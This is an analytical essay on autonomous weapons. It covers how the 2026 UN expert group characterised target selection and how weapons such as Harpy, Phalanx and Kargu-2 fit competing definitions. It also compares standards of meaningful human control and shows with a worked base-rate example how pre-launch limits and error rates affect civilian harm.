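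If "all enemy tanks in this valley" counted as a "group of targets", people would determine the group every time they wrote a profile, and no weapon would ever count as choosing its own targets. The chair resolved this problem in his statement of 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that a specific group is one that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system only a category or class, and it works out which objects to attack, it still falls within the characterization.

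The exclusion applies when a commander has found a column of tanks on a road and sends a munition against that column without deciding which tank it hits, but not when the commander sends the same munition to hit any tank it finds in the valley. The chair deliberately wrote "specific group of targets" rather than "group of specific targets" because the second wording would have treated each tank as an individual target.

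The distinction is sound but weakens as time passes. If the column scatters, or a bus joins it, the munition may strike something nobody had in mind when they determined the group. The chair's explanation doesn't cover how long a group stays "specific" after people last saw it. On 31 August some delegations had asked for a "temporal element" in the same sub-paragraph, perhaps for related reasons.

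### Capability rather than purpose

The chair also recorded that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. He added that the Group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them.

This prevents a manufacturer from taking a munition outside the text by calling it defensive or saying that it is mainly a surveillance drone. Capability is also easier to check than a stated purpose, which may change with the next customer. In August, the ICRC had urged states not to narrow paragraph 25, which it called "workable and principled" (ICRC, 2026). The chair's reading is about as broad as the ICRC could have hoped for.

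The drawback is that capability and the exclusion can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Mini Harpy, which IAI sells with both autonomous and operator-controlled modes, is always capable of choosing a target, but when its operator picks the radar, a person has determined the specific target. The chair said that the opening of the paragraph and its sub-paragraphs form a single package, but the transcript is garbled where he draws the conclusion. The most sensible reading is that capability decides whether a weapon can come under the text at all, and the exclusion then removes particular attacks. Otherwise, having an operator-controlled mode could exempt a weapon permanently, or an army would have to treat a strike as autonomous even when a person had picked the target.

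It is also unclear whether "capable" includes what a weapon could do after an upgrade. Almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor could run target-recognition software if somebody installed it, so counting upgrades would include most armed drones. A reviewer should therefore probably judge the system as currently configured, including any mode the crew have switched off.

No delegation objected to the chair's understandings when he invited comments. Türkiye, speaking on other matters, said it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive. The understandings are good evidence of what the Group meant, but neither they nor the report is binding. In November states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument without committing to a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

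### Sorting the weapons

The table applies the three definitions to six weapons. "Outside" means that the definition doesn't treat the weapon as autonomous.

| Weapon | What settles the particular object struck | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | UN Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-guided bomb | A person | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Drone that locks on after a pilot picks the target | A person | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
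| Mine | Whoever sets it off | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way | Not covered | Outside, in most states' view |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous, on the chair's reading |
| Harpy | The munition | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Autonomous if the reported capability was real | The same | The same |

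A coordinate-guided bomb may steer itself all the way down, but it can't compare one target with another. If the coordinates are wrong, it will hit the wrong building, and the mistake will belong to whoever supplied them. Some missiles also sense the target and adjust their point of impact. Sari doesn't count this as selection either, because the missile is still aiming at the object a person chose.

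Whether a missile chooses its own targets can depend on how it is fired. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals. When a crew fire it at a radar they have already located, they have selected the target. But if they set it to attack any radar of a given type within a search area, it does much the same job as Harpy.

Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, can complete an attack by itself after a person has selected the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. It follows and strikes the target autonomously but doesn't choose it, so it belongs with the guided bomb. A reviewer should still ask what such a drone does if it loses the target behind a building. If it breaks off the attack or returns control to the pilot, a person still decides what it strikes. If the software may lock on to the next vehicle that looks similar, the drone has begun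 to select targets itself.

Experts disagree about mines because two sensible tests give opposite results. The ICRC counts a mine as autonomous because the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will set it off. But, as Sari says, a mine simply reacts, without applying discriminating criteria or choosing between candidates. An anti-vehicle mine that needs a vehicle's weight to set it off does discriminate a little. The Group has generally left mines to Amended Protocol II, which already regulates them. Whether a mine chooses its target is therefore the wrong question, and a mine that doesn't choose is still dangerous to anyone near it.

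Phalanx searches for incoming threats, evaluates them, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, without input from its operator during the engagement. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that Phalanx doesn't select targets by its own reasoning, because it detects them using parameters that a controller has specified. That argument is too broad, because it would also exempt Harpy. The chair's explanation of categories suggests that Phalanx is autonomous, and on his reading its defensive purpose is irrelevant. Classifying it as autonomous doesn't make it unacceptable. It fires at missiles and aircraft, usually where there are few civilians, and the December draft allowed states to exclude certain types of system later.

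People often cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, as the first autonomous weapon to attack human beings. The claim comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya, which described the munition's use against retreating forces in March 2020 and its true "fire, forget and find" capability. Having that capability does not establish that a Kargu-2 picked out a particular person or vehicle by itself, or that anyone died in such an attack.

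Sari adds that the panel's account does not show that the munition carried out the earlier stages of targeting, such as developing and validating targets. That is true, but Harpy doesn't perform those stages either, and Sari still treats it as selecting its targets, so skipping them wouldn't mean that Kargu-2 doesn't select its own. If the panel was right about the capability, Kargu-2 meets all three definitions whether or not it chose a target in Libya.

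### Civilian machines and civilian parts

A robotaxi does something very like profile matching when it classifies pedestrians and vehicles. Even under a capability test, though, the UN text would not cover a taxi in ordinary service, because every version has required one or more weapons in the combination and the taxi contains none.

The Group never defined "weapon", so the word keeps its ordinary meaning, which depends on what a thing is designed or intended for. A reviewer therefore considers purpose when deciding whether the combination includes a weapon, but not when assessing what the combination can do. Like the pickup with a remote gunner, a driverless car carrying a gun that somebody aims by radio link is not an autonomous weapon. If the car's own perception software decided whom the gun fired at, the combination would meet the UN characterization, even if the manufacturer had built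 the software to avoid pedestrians.

Civilian parts already turn up in weapons of this kind. In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the wreckage. This small computer, which Nvidia did not design specifically for military use, handles computer vision well on little power, so it is equally suited to a delivery robot and a munition. Paragraph 25 does not cover the computer alone, but having a civilian part does not exempt the armed drone.

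It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether this drone chose its own target, because reports differ on what its operators specified. Help Net Security reports that they programmed it to fly towards the area and the software selected the object to attack. Outlook India reports that they directed it towards the petrol station itself, where the software appears to have picked out the propane tanks. If the operators chose the station, the software may only have refined the point of impact, as some guided missiles do, but if they chose only a district, the software selected the target. The wreckage can show what the drone was capable of, but investigators would also need its mission settings, or testimony from the people who launched it, to know how much the operators left to the software.

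## Choosing a standard of human control

Harpy chooses its own targets, but that alone doesn't make it unlawful or unacceptable to use. Someone still has to decide how much human control is enough. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several standards, which differ partly because people want control for different reasons.

### What control is for

Human control helps people obey the rules of war. Those rules bind people, not weapons, so a commander must know enough about an attack to judge whether it is lawful and be able to act on that judgement.

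Human control may also protect civilians, because a person can catch mistakes that software makes. *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), by the Italian academics Amoroso and Tamburrini, argues that systems built with machine learning are prone to strange and potentially catastrophic errors that a human operator would easily notice. But machines could still turn out to make fewer mistakes than people. Russia's delegate told other states in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that autonomous weapons have big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law. If a machine did harm fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would, the aim of protecting civilians would favour removing human control.

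The argument from dignity, as Amoroso and Tamburrini put it, is that the victims of an autonomous weapon can't appeal to the humanity they share with the person on the other side, because no person is deciding their fate. This argument doesn't depend on error rates. It applies most strongly to weapons that target individual people and less strongly to Harpy, which targets radars, although radars have crews. One objection is that victims can't appeal to an artillery shell either, but in that case a person did at least decide to shell their position.

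A post on the ICRC's blog, which doesn't represent the organisation's policy, suggests making dignity a separate requirement for human involvement instead of treating it as part of control. That seems right, because a commander could know exactly what a weapon will do, and so control its effects very well, and still let software choose which soldier to kill.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

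People also want human control so that somebody is answerable when a weapon kills the wrong people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it learns after they deliver it. The commander sent it out but didn't choose this target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it seems to blame the commander for its choice. The weapon chose the target, but punishing a machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

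The main reply is that the commander is responsible for launching the weapon, whatever it does next. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying that the dog chose the child. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon without good grounds for predicting what it will hit is to blame for taking that risk. Sparrow had in mind machines that learn and adapt, and his argument is much weaker when applied to Harpy, which compares radio signals with a stored library.

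This reply works better in ethics than in a criminal court. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that convicting someone of an international crime requires proving their state of mind, which may be impossible when the weapon was complex and many people were involved. A careless commander may have had neither the intent nor the knowledge that prosecutors usually have to prove. The responsibility gap is therefore real but narrower than Sparrow thought. It arises mainly when people launch weapons they don't understand well, so a standard that forbids such launches would close most of it.

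Putting a person in charge without giving them real control can make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator may absorb the blame despite having had little power over what happened, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. The US Navy seems to have done something similar when it blamed the crew of the *John S. McCain*, whose steering system had a confusing design. If a C-RAM gun shot down a friendly helicopter, investigators would find that an operator had certified the target, perhaps with only seconds to decide. An army could meet a requirement for an "answerable person" by appointing a scapegoat, so a useful standard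 must also require that this person had the knowledge and power to prevent the harm.

### Article 36 and the individual attack

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 commentary on British policy, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The group takes its name from the treaty article requiring weapons reviews. In a 2016 background paper, the group derived the phrase from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, so some control is necessary. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, doesn't have control in any substantial sense, so the control has to be more than nominal.

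The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were dropping the last three words, which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The omission matters because the rules of war require commanders to make legal judgements about attacks. One attack may include several strikes, for example on the vehicles of a single convoy. But if a commander could call a week-long hunt for radars across a province "an attack", one judgement at the start would cover every strike. Article 36 fears that the use of autonomous weapons will broaden the concept of an attack until the legal judgement is too general to protect anyone.

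The 2016 paper breaks control down into four elements:

- **Technology.** It should be predictable and reliable, which includes failing without causing harm, and its users should be able to understand how it works.
- **Information.** The user needs to know what result the commander wants, which objects the weapon will treat as targets (including unintended ones), how large an area its warhead affects, and whether civilians are nearby.
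- **Timely judgement and action.** A person has to decide while the information is still good. If the weapon operates for a long time, somebody may also need to be able to stop it.
- **Accountability.** This covers the commander and also those who make and maintain the technology and supply the information.

Reviewers can use these elements to decide what evidence to collect, which is an advantage over the bare phrase, but the elements don't specify how much control is enough. Two honest reviewers could work through all four and disagree about the same munition. Article 36 accepts the lack of a threshold and says that it always meant the phrase to structure a debate rather than end it. It also argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states define them. The closest thing to a rule in the paper is the observation that, in environments of equal complexity,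 a larger area or a longer flight reduces control, but the paper doesn't propose numerical limits.

### Information at launch and "appropriate" judgement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, started from how armed forces already fight. According to UNIDIR, Scharre had objected in 2014 that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards. A standard that ordinary artillery would fail doesn't help much in judging what is new about Harpy.

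In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre therefore propose a less demanding standard. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their actions are lawful. Finally, designers must have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

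This account differs from the Article 36 paper mainly in that it doesn't call for a way to intervene after launch. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet few people think gunners therefore lack control. But a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours, and what its crew knew at launch may no longer be true when it strikes. Horowitz and Scharre's test is too weak if reviewers ask only what the crew knew at launch. It can deal with this problem if they read "enough information" as information that will stay accurate until the last possible strike.

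The main requirement of American policy, in Directive 3000.09, is that designers make sure a weapon's users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The requirement avoids the word "control", which suggests some continuing power over the weapon, whereas people can exercise judgment entirely before launch. UNIDIR considered "judgment" the more passive word. "Appropriate" lets the level vary from one weapon to another and sets no minimum.

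The American position is more specific than this phrase suggests. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate said in the last week of the Geneva talks that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. The delegate also said that it is sometimes not feasible to intervene during an operation or deactivate the weapon. So an American commander always has to consider the consequences beforehand but doesn't always need a way to stop the weapon.

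Allies word the standard differently. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" in one policy and endorses "meaningful human control" in another, while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It says these formulas are closely related and all rest on the same law, but the differences can still cause trouble. The Cove imagines an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's software and must ask a legal officer whose standard applies. In its view, Australian commanders in coalitions already work to whatever standard the ally built into the tool.

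### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a more precise standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility. According to that theory, people control their actions if the process that produces them is their own and responds to reasons. Their standard has two conditions.

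The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "System" here includes the people and procedures as well as the machine. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air defences without killing civilians. Harpy responds to the first part of that aim, since it attacks radars and ignores lorries, but not to the second, because a school bus next to a radar doesn't change the signal. The whole system can still meet the condition if somebody is watching the area and can call off the strike. Otherwise, it fails wherever a bus might plausibly turn up.

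Tracking is therefore a test of what *would* happen if the facts were different, so a successful strike doesn't prove control. Having a person approve every target isn't enough for control either, because an operator with no information about civilians would approve the same strikes whether or not civilians were there.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and its possible effects, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This rules out Elish's scapegoat, who bears the responsibility without the understanding. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three common ways to fail to meet this condition: the person may be poorly trained on the system, trust it too much, or know too little about its surroundings.

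Tracing is hard to satisfy because the knowledge it requires may be split between people. The engineer who knows when Harpy's software confuses two signals may know nothing about the battlefield, and the commander may have the opposite problem. If neither can combine the two kinds of knowledge, nobody meets the condition. Tracking is difficult too, because no reviewer can test a system against every morally relevant fact. The two conditions are more useful for explaining why an arrangement isn't real control than for showing that one is.

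### Letting the standard vary

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to apply one formula to every weapon, as all the standards so far do, even if some of the formulas are flexible. They reject a Dutch proposal, the "wider loop", under which commanders need to exercise control only at the planning stage, because conditions may change while a weapon loiters. But they also reject demanding the same close control of every weapon, since a gun that shoots down incoming rockets doesn't raise the same problems as a weapon that hunts for people in a town.

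One scale of human control has five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1 a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2 software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3 software selects a target and a person must approve it. At level 4 software selects and attacks the target while a person supervises and can veto. At level 5 nobody takes part after activation.

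Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, depending on the mission, where it takes place and how the machine works. For example, Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept level 4 for Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. For a sentry gun in a military zone without civilians, they want at least level 3, so that a person can check whether somebody is surrendering. They treat loitering, learning and swarming as strong reasons for returning to levels 1 and 2, because each makes a weapon less predictable.

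This is the only standard here that clearly covers a weapon nobody has discussed yet, by requiring a person to choose its targets. But the levels don't guarantee much by themselves. An operator with two seconds to choose from a list is formally at level 2 but may know less than a well-briefed commander at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this with separate duties to train operators and to build machines that produce intelligible explanations for their suggestions. They admit that present technology makes such explanations difficult for the more advanced AI weapons. The standard is also politically difficult because states would have to agree on each exception, and they have already struggled to agree on a phrase.

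### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The Geneva group never adopted the word "meaningful". Belgium's delegate recalled in September that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control". UNODA's programme for that week lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) used the wording "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation objected that the term was new and that the rules of war do not require it, and opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package". In the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment", and delegates used that order when they described the finished text. The reference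 to context moved to a separate paragraph.

Reversing the order of the nouns matters because "human", which applied to both in the old phrase, clearly applies only to "judgment" in the new one. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. In the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate warned that unqualified "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself. The delegate said that control is as human as judgment because only people limit an area or write a target profile.

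Israel supported the change for the opposite reason. Its delegate said that the old phrase suggested ongoing human control over the weapon, when people might exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also welcomed the change. In its view, direct human action is only one of many kinds of control that armed forces use, which also include technical limits on the machine and on where they use it. It held that people must supply the legal judgement that those controls put into effect.

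A second dispute was more important in practice. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would be lawful. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy this paragraph by making that determination in good faith, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the law sometimes requires commanders to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so a decision before activation isn't always enough.

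Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway answered that people need this ability only when the law requires a judgement. This is the best version of Ireland's proposal. It wouldn't prohibit an interceptor with a ten-second flight, but sending a munition out for hours with no means of recall would be hard to justify unless the area was very unlikely to change.

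According to the same United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate took a middle position, saying that the rules of war don't necessarily require direct control over the weapon but do require people to control its *effects* in the particular attack. The delegate added that the draft's practical measures, such as limits on targets, area and duration, had to be compulsory. Australia and Canada disagreed and wanted the measures to depend on the circumstances.

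States could agree on the final wording partly because they interpreted it differently. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. China had argued for keeping "human" in front of both nouns, but it also wanted to remove duration and geographical scope from the list of limits. A government's support for the word "control" is therefore a poor guide to how much restraint it will accept.

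Supporters of a treaty see the phrase as a starting point. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria told states that humans must always remain in control and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of the weapon is a key part of that control.

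A reviewer can cite the phrase as evidence that states agree on the need for human judgement, but can't use it to decide a disputed case. A government that relies entirely on a decision before launch and one that insists on a means of recall can both claim to follow it.

### Two objections to the whole idea

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate ignores how armed forces plan attacks. In practice, everyone who takes part in the staged targeting process shares control, but people picture one operator and one weapon. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target and has to trust coordinates that others prepared. This pilot has hardly any meaningful control when judged alone, but it would be odd to say that nobody controls the attack.

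Ekelhof is right about the bomb, and her point weakens any test based only on the last person to press a button. But the bomb favours her argument because the planners chose that very building. With Harpy, nobody has studied the particular radar it will hit or what stands next to it. Planning contributes less control the later the target is chosen. Her objection also weakens the 2016 elements less than it weakens the slogan, since Article 36 allows information to come from a wider system and only insists that somebody bring it together into an informed judgement.

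The blog post hosted by the ICRC, which grew out of a 2018 workshop, contains a more radical objection. People write the software that determines when an autonomous weapon attacks and how it responds to changes, so the weapon carries out a decision process that people defined earlier. Using it is therefore a way of exercising human control. On this view, an army deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon is choosing between a human decision made live and one specified in advance.

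This is a helpful correction to talk of machines "taking over", and the post accepts that some attacks may need a great deal of direct human involvement as well as programming. But a programmer's control is limited. The engineer who compiled Harpy's library decided which signals count as a match, perhaps years before the war, but couldn't have known that the enemy would park a radar outside a clinic on a particular morning. The law requires a judgement about the circumstances that morning, which only somebody who knows about them can make.

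The argument is weaker still for weapons that learn. One reader of the post asked how programmers could control what a machine learns after they finish programming it. The author replied that developers would have to restrict what it can learn and verify that every result stays within legal limits, but left open whether each significant new behaviour would need another legal review. If developers can't verify that the weapon will stay within those limits, the claim that it only carries out their decisions is no longer convincing.

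### Applying the standards to Harpy

A crew might launch Harpy in either of two situations, with no way to recall it. In the first, Harpy flies over empty desert for one hour. Recent reconnaissance found no civilians and showed that only military radars operate there, but not exactly where they are. In the second, it flies over a populated district for several hours, and the crew has no fresh intelligence.

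| Standard | Desert, one hour | Populated district, several hours | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Arguably allowed | Not allowed | Whether one judgement can cover every possible strike |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Allowed | Not allowed | What the crew knows |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Not excluded by the formula | What commanders and reviewers think appropriate |
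| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Allowed if civilians are very unlikely to arrive | Not allowed | Whether anyone or anything would respond to civilians |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not allowed unless states agree an exception | Not allowed | Whether a person chooses the target |
| UN wording of 2026 | Allowed | Disputed | Whether a decision before launch is enough |

The table applies only the standards of control. The rules of war also apply, and they would probably forbid the second launch whichever of the six standards is used, because the crew has done little to verify what the weapon might hit. An American lawyer could therefore reach the same result as Article 36 through the duty to take precautions. An explicit standard has the advantage that designers and buyers can use it years before there is a particular attack to assess.

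The main disagreement is over launching Harpy in the desert, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid even though it seems unlikely to hurt any civilian. That looks too strict for a single launch. It makes more sense as a treaty rule, because an army that owns Harpy for the desert will still own it when the fighting reaches a town, and the next commander may be less careful. A reviewer judging a particular use will do better with Horowitz and Scharre's information test, if the test also requires the information to stay accurate for the whole flight. When that isn't possible, the reviewer should require a working means of intervention, as Article 36 suggests, and a named person who meets the tracing condition.

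Switching to a munition with an operator, such as Mini Harpy in its man-in-the-loop mode, would satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini's default in both places if the operator really chose the target. In the populated district, it would satisfy the tracking condition only if the operator could also see what was around the radar, because a radio signal doesn't show whether there is a school next door.

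## Setting limits before an autonomous weapon is launched

If a crew can't recall Harpy after launch, it has to exercise all its control beforehand, by setting operating limits on what the munition may attack, where and for how long. How much these limits protect civilians depends heavily on what else is in the search area, and the protection can be far weaker than you would expect from the weapon's error rate.

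### The limits in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS proposed in its draft of 18 December 2025 that states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, for instance by learning during the flight. They should ensure, too, that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.

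The limit on target types matters because a target profile describes an object's physical characteristics and can't show who is using the object. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes, and looks the same throughout. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike.

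Area and duration have to be set together. In a smaller area, the weapon usually encounters fewer civilian objects, and a shorter flight leaves less time for the situation to change after the last reconnaissance. But an hour above a busy crossroads may expose more civilians than a day above a salt flat.

A cap on engagements limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake. Each Harpy can attack only once because it destroys itself in the attack, but an army that launches twenty has to plan for twenty strikes. An automatic gun has no cap unless someone sets one.

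The draft also restricts changes to the mission, because the other limits would achieve little if the software could rewrite them. The word "significantly" makes this restriction hard to interpret. Türkiye told the Group, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that it understood the paragraph to permit autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised, including navigation and self-protection. Navigation seems harmless, because a munition that flies around a storm is still on the same mission. Self-protection is more troubling, because a weapon that fires back at whatever threatens it may be attacking a new type of target. A reviewer could reasonably treat any change to the targets, area, duration or number of strikes as significant, and a change of route within the area as insignificant.

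The draft joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a weapon with a timer and no radio link would comply. A timer limits how long the weapon operates, but it does not protect a school bus that arrives before the time runs out. Reviewers should also ask what happens when a limit fails. For example, they should ask whether the weapon breaks off or keeps searching when an enemy jams its satellite navigation, because it can stay within a boundary only if it can determine its position.

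### What survived into the September 2026 report

The Group's final report is weaker than the December draft, although the public accounts leave some gaps.

| Provision in the December draft | Position in the final report |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements | Uncertain |
| No significant change of mission by the system | Probably cut on the last day |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Uncertain |
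| Use only against military objects | Cut from the draft by July |
| No manufacture or transfer of systems that can't comply with the rules of war | Cut on 3 September |
| No use if the effects can't be anticipated and limited | Probably kept |

In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained why he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision.

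The rule on changes of mission seems to have been dropped later. Türkiye was still interpreting it on the evening of 4 September, but the following week France listed limits on a system's modification of its mission parameters among the missing elements, according to the United Nations transcript. The timing fits a complaint quoted in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, where Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that states' work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day and removed a requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

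It is harder to tell what happened to the four limits on scale. Italy said after the talks that the report contains measures that put control and judgment into practice, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance, but neither specified which measures it meant. The official text is therefore worth checking before citing the September report for a limit on area or duration. A reviewer can still cite earlier non-binding measures. A former US delegate writes in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that the Group had already reached consensus on measures that include self-deactivation and limits on target types and the number of engagements.

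Human Rights Watch found that the final text also dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This may be the most damaging cut, because nobody can set sensible limits on a weapon without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

### How a 1% error rate can make a third of the matches wrong

In a hypothetical example, a search area holds 200 civilian vehicles and 4 military ones. The weapon wrongly matches 1% of the civilian vehicles to its target profile and correctly matches 90% of the military ones. On average, it makes 2 wrong matches (1% of 200) and 3.6 correct ones (90% of 4), so about 36% of its matches (2 of 5.6) are civilian vehicles.

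The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this weapon ignores 99% of civilian vehicles. But the commander needs to know how likely it is that a given *match* is wrong, and this depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for each military one. In general,

share of matches that are wrong = (C × f) ÷ (C × f + M × d)

where C and M are the numbers of civilian and military vehicles, f is the rate of false matches and d is the rate at which the weapon finds real targets. The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves f at 1%.

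| Situation | Wrong matches | Right matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 3.6 | 36% |
| Half as many civilian vehicles | 1 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Three of the four military vehicles have left | 2 | 0.9 | 69% |
| Traffic brings the civilian total to 600 | 6 | 3.6 | 63% |
| Camouflage halves the detection rate | 2 | 1.8 | 53% |

A smaller search area could produce the results in the second row with the same software, but only if planners know where the military vehicles are and exclude streets that have none. If they cut the area in half at random, they will tend to exclude the same proportion of military and civilian vehicles, and about 36% of the matches will still be wrong.

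The fourth row shows the effect of a long mission. Suppose 200 new civilian vehicles drive through in each of the next two hours while the military vehicles stay where they are. Most of the weapon's matches are now wrong, even though it is as accurate as before.

A cap on engagements doesn't solve this problem either, because it reduces the number of victims but barely changes the chance that any given strike hits a civilian vehicle. A weapon that meets the vehicles in random order and may strike only once still has roughly a one-in-three chance of hitting a civilian one.

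The ICRC's test is even harder to pass because it covers every possible strike. If errors are independent, the chance of wrongly matching at least one of 200 civilian vehicles is about 87%. A commander who knew these figures could hardly claim to meet that test.

### Why the error rate doesn't stay at 1%

The 1% figure comes from a test and holds only under similar conditions. Trees and walls hide parts of a vehicle, so software that performs well on open ground may do much worse in a village. Heat sensors detect a different scene at noon, when parked cars are hot, than at night.

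An enemy will also try to change the rate. Dummy launchers attract strikes, and if soldiers put them next to houses, a weapon that hits a dummy may kill the people inside. Camouflage makes real targets harder to find, so a larger share of matches are wrong even when the weapon mistakes no more civilian vehicles than before. If engineers respond by accepting looser matches, the false-match rate rises too. If it rose from 1% to 3%, the original example would have 6 wrong matches and 3.6 right ones.

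Averages can also hide errors that occur together. If the software mistakes one model of delivery van for a rocket launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with every van of that model. A depot with 30 of them could then produce 30 wrong matches in one afternoon.

The December draft called for testing to include realistic simulations of operational environments, and the ICRC wanted the environments to vary too. A buyer should therefore ask where, when and against what a manufacturer measured the error rate, and whether anyone was trying to deceive the weapon at the time, because the figure is of little use to a commander without this information.

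### When people have to verify the target

Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. They can do most of this checking before launch if they aim a bomb at a particular building. Lawyers disagree about when the duty ends for a weapon that finds its own target.

According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must fulfil the duty to verify the target before activating the weapon. In the ICRC's view, people must make the legal assessment and may never delegate it to a machine. Sari replies that nobody can complete the verification at that point, because the duty concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will strike and continues until a person or a machine has identified that target.

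He breaks verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the target is lawful, and confirms that the object about to be struck is the one the information describes. Harpy's crew can do much of the first three steps before launch, at least for a category of radars. The crew can't do the fourth then, because the weapon hasn't yet detected a particular radar.

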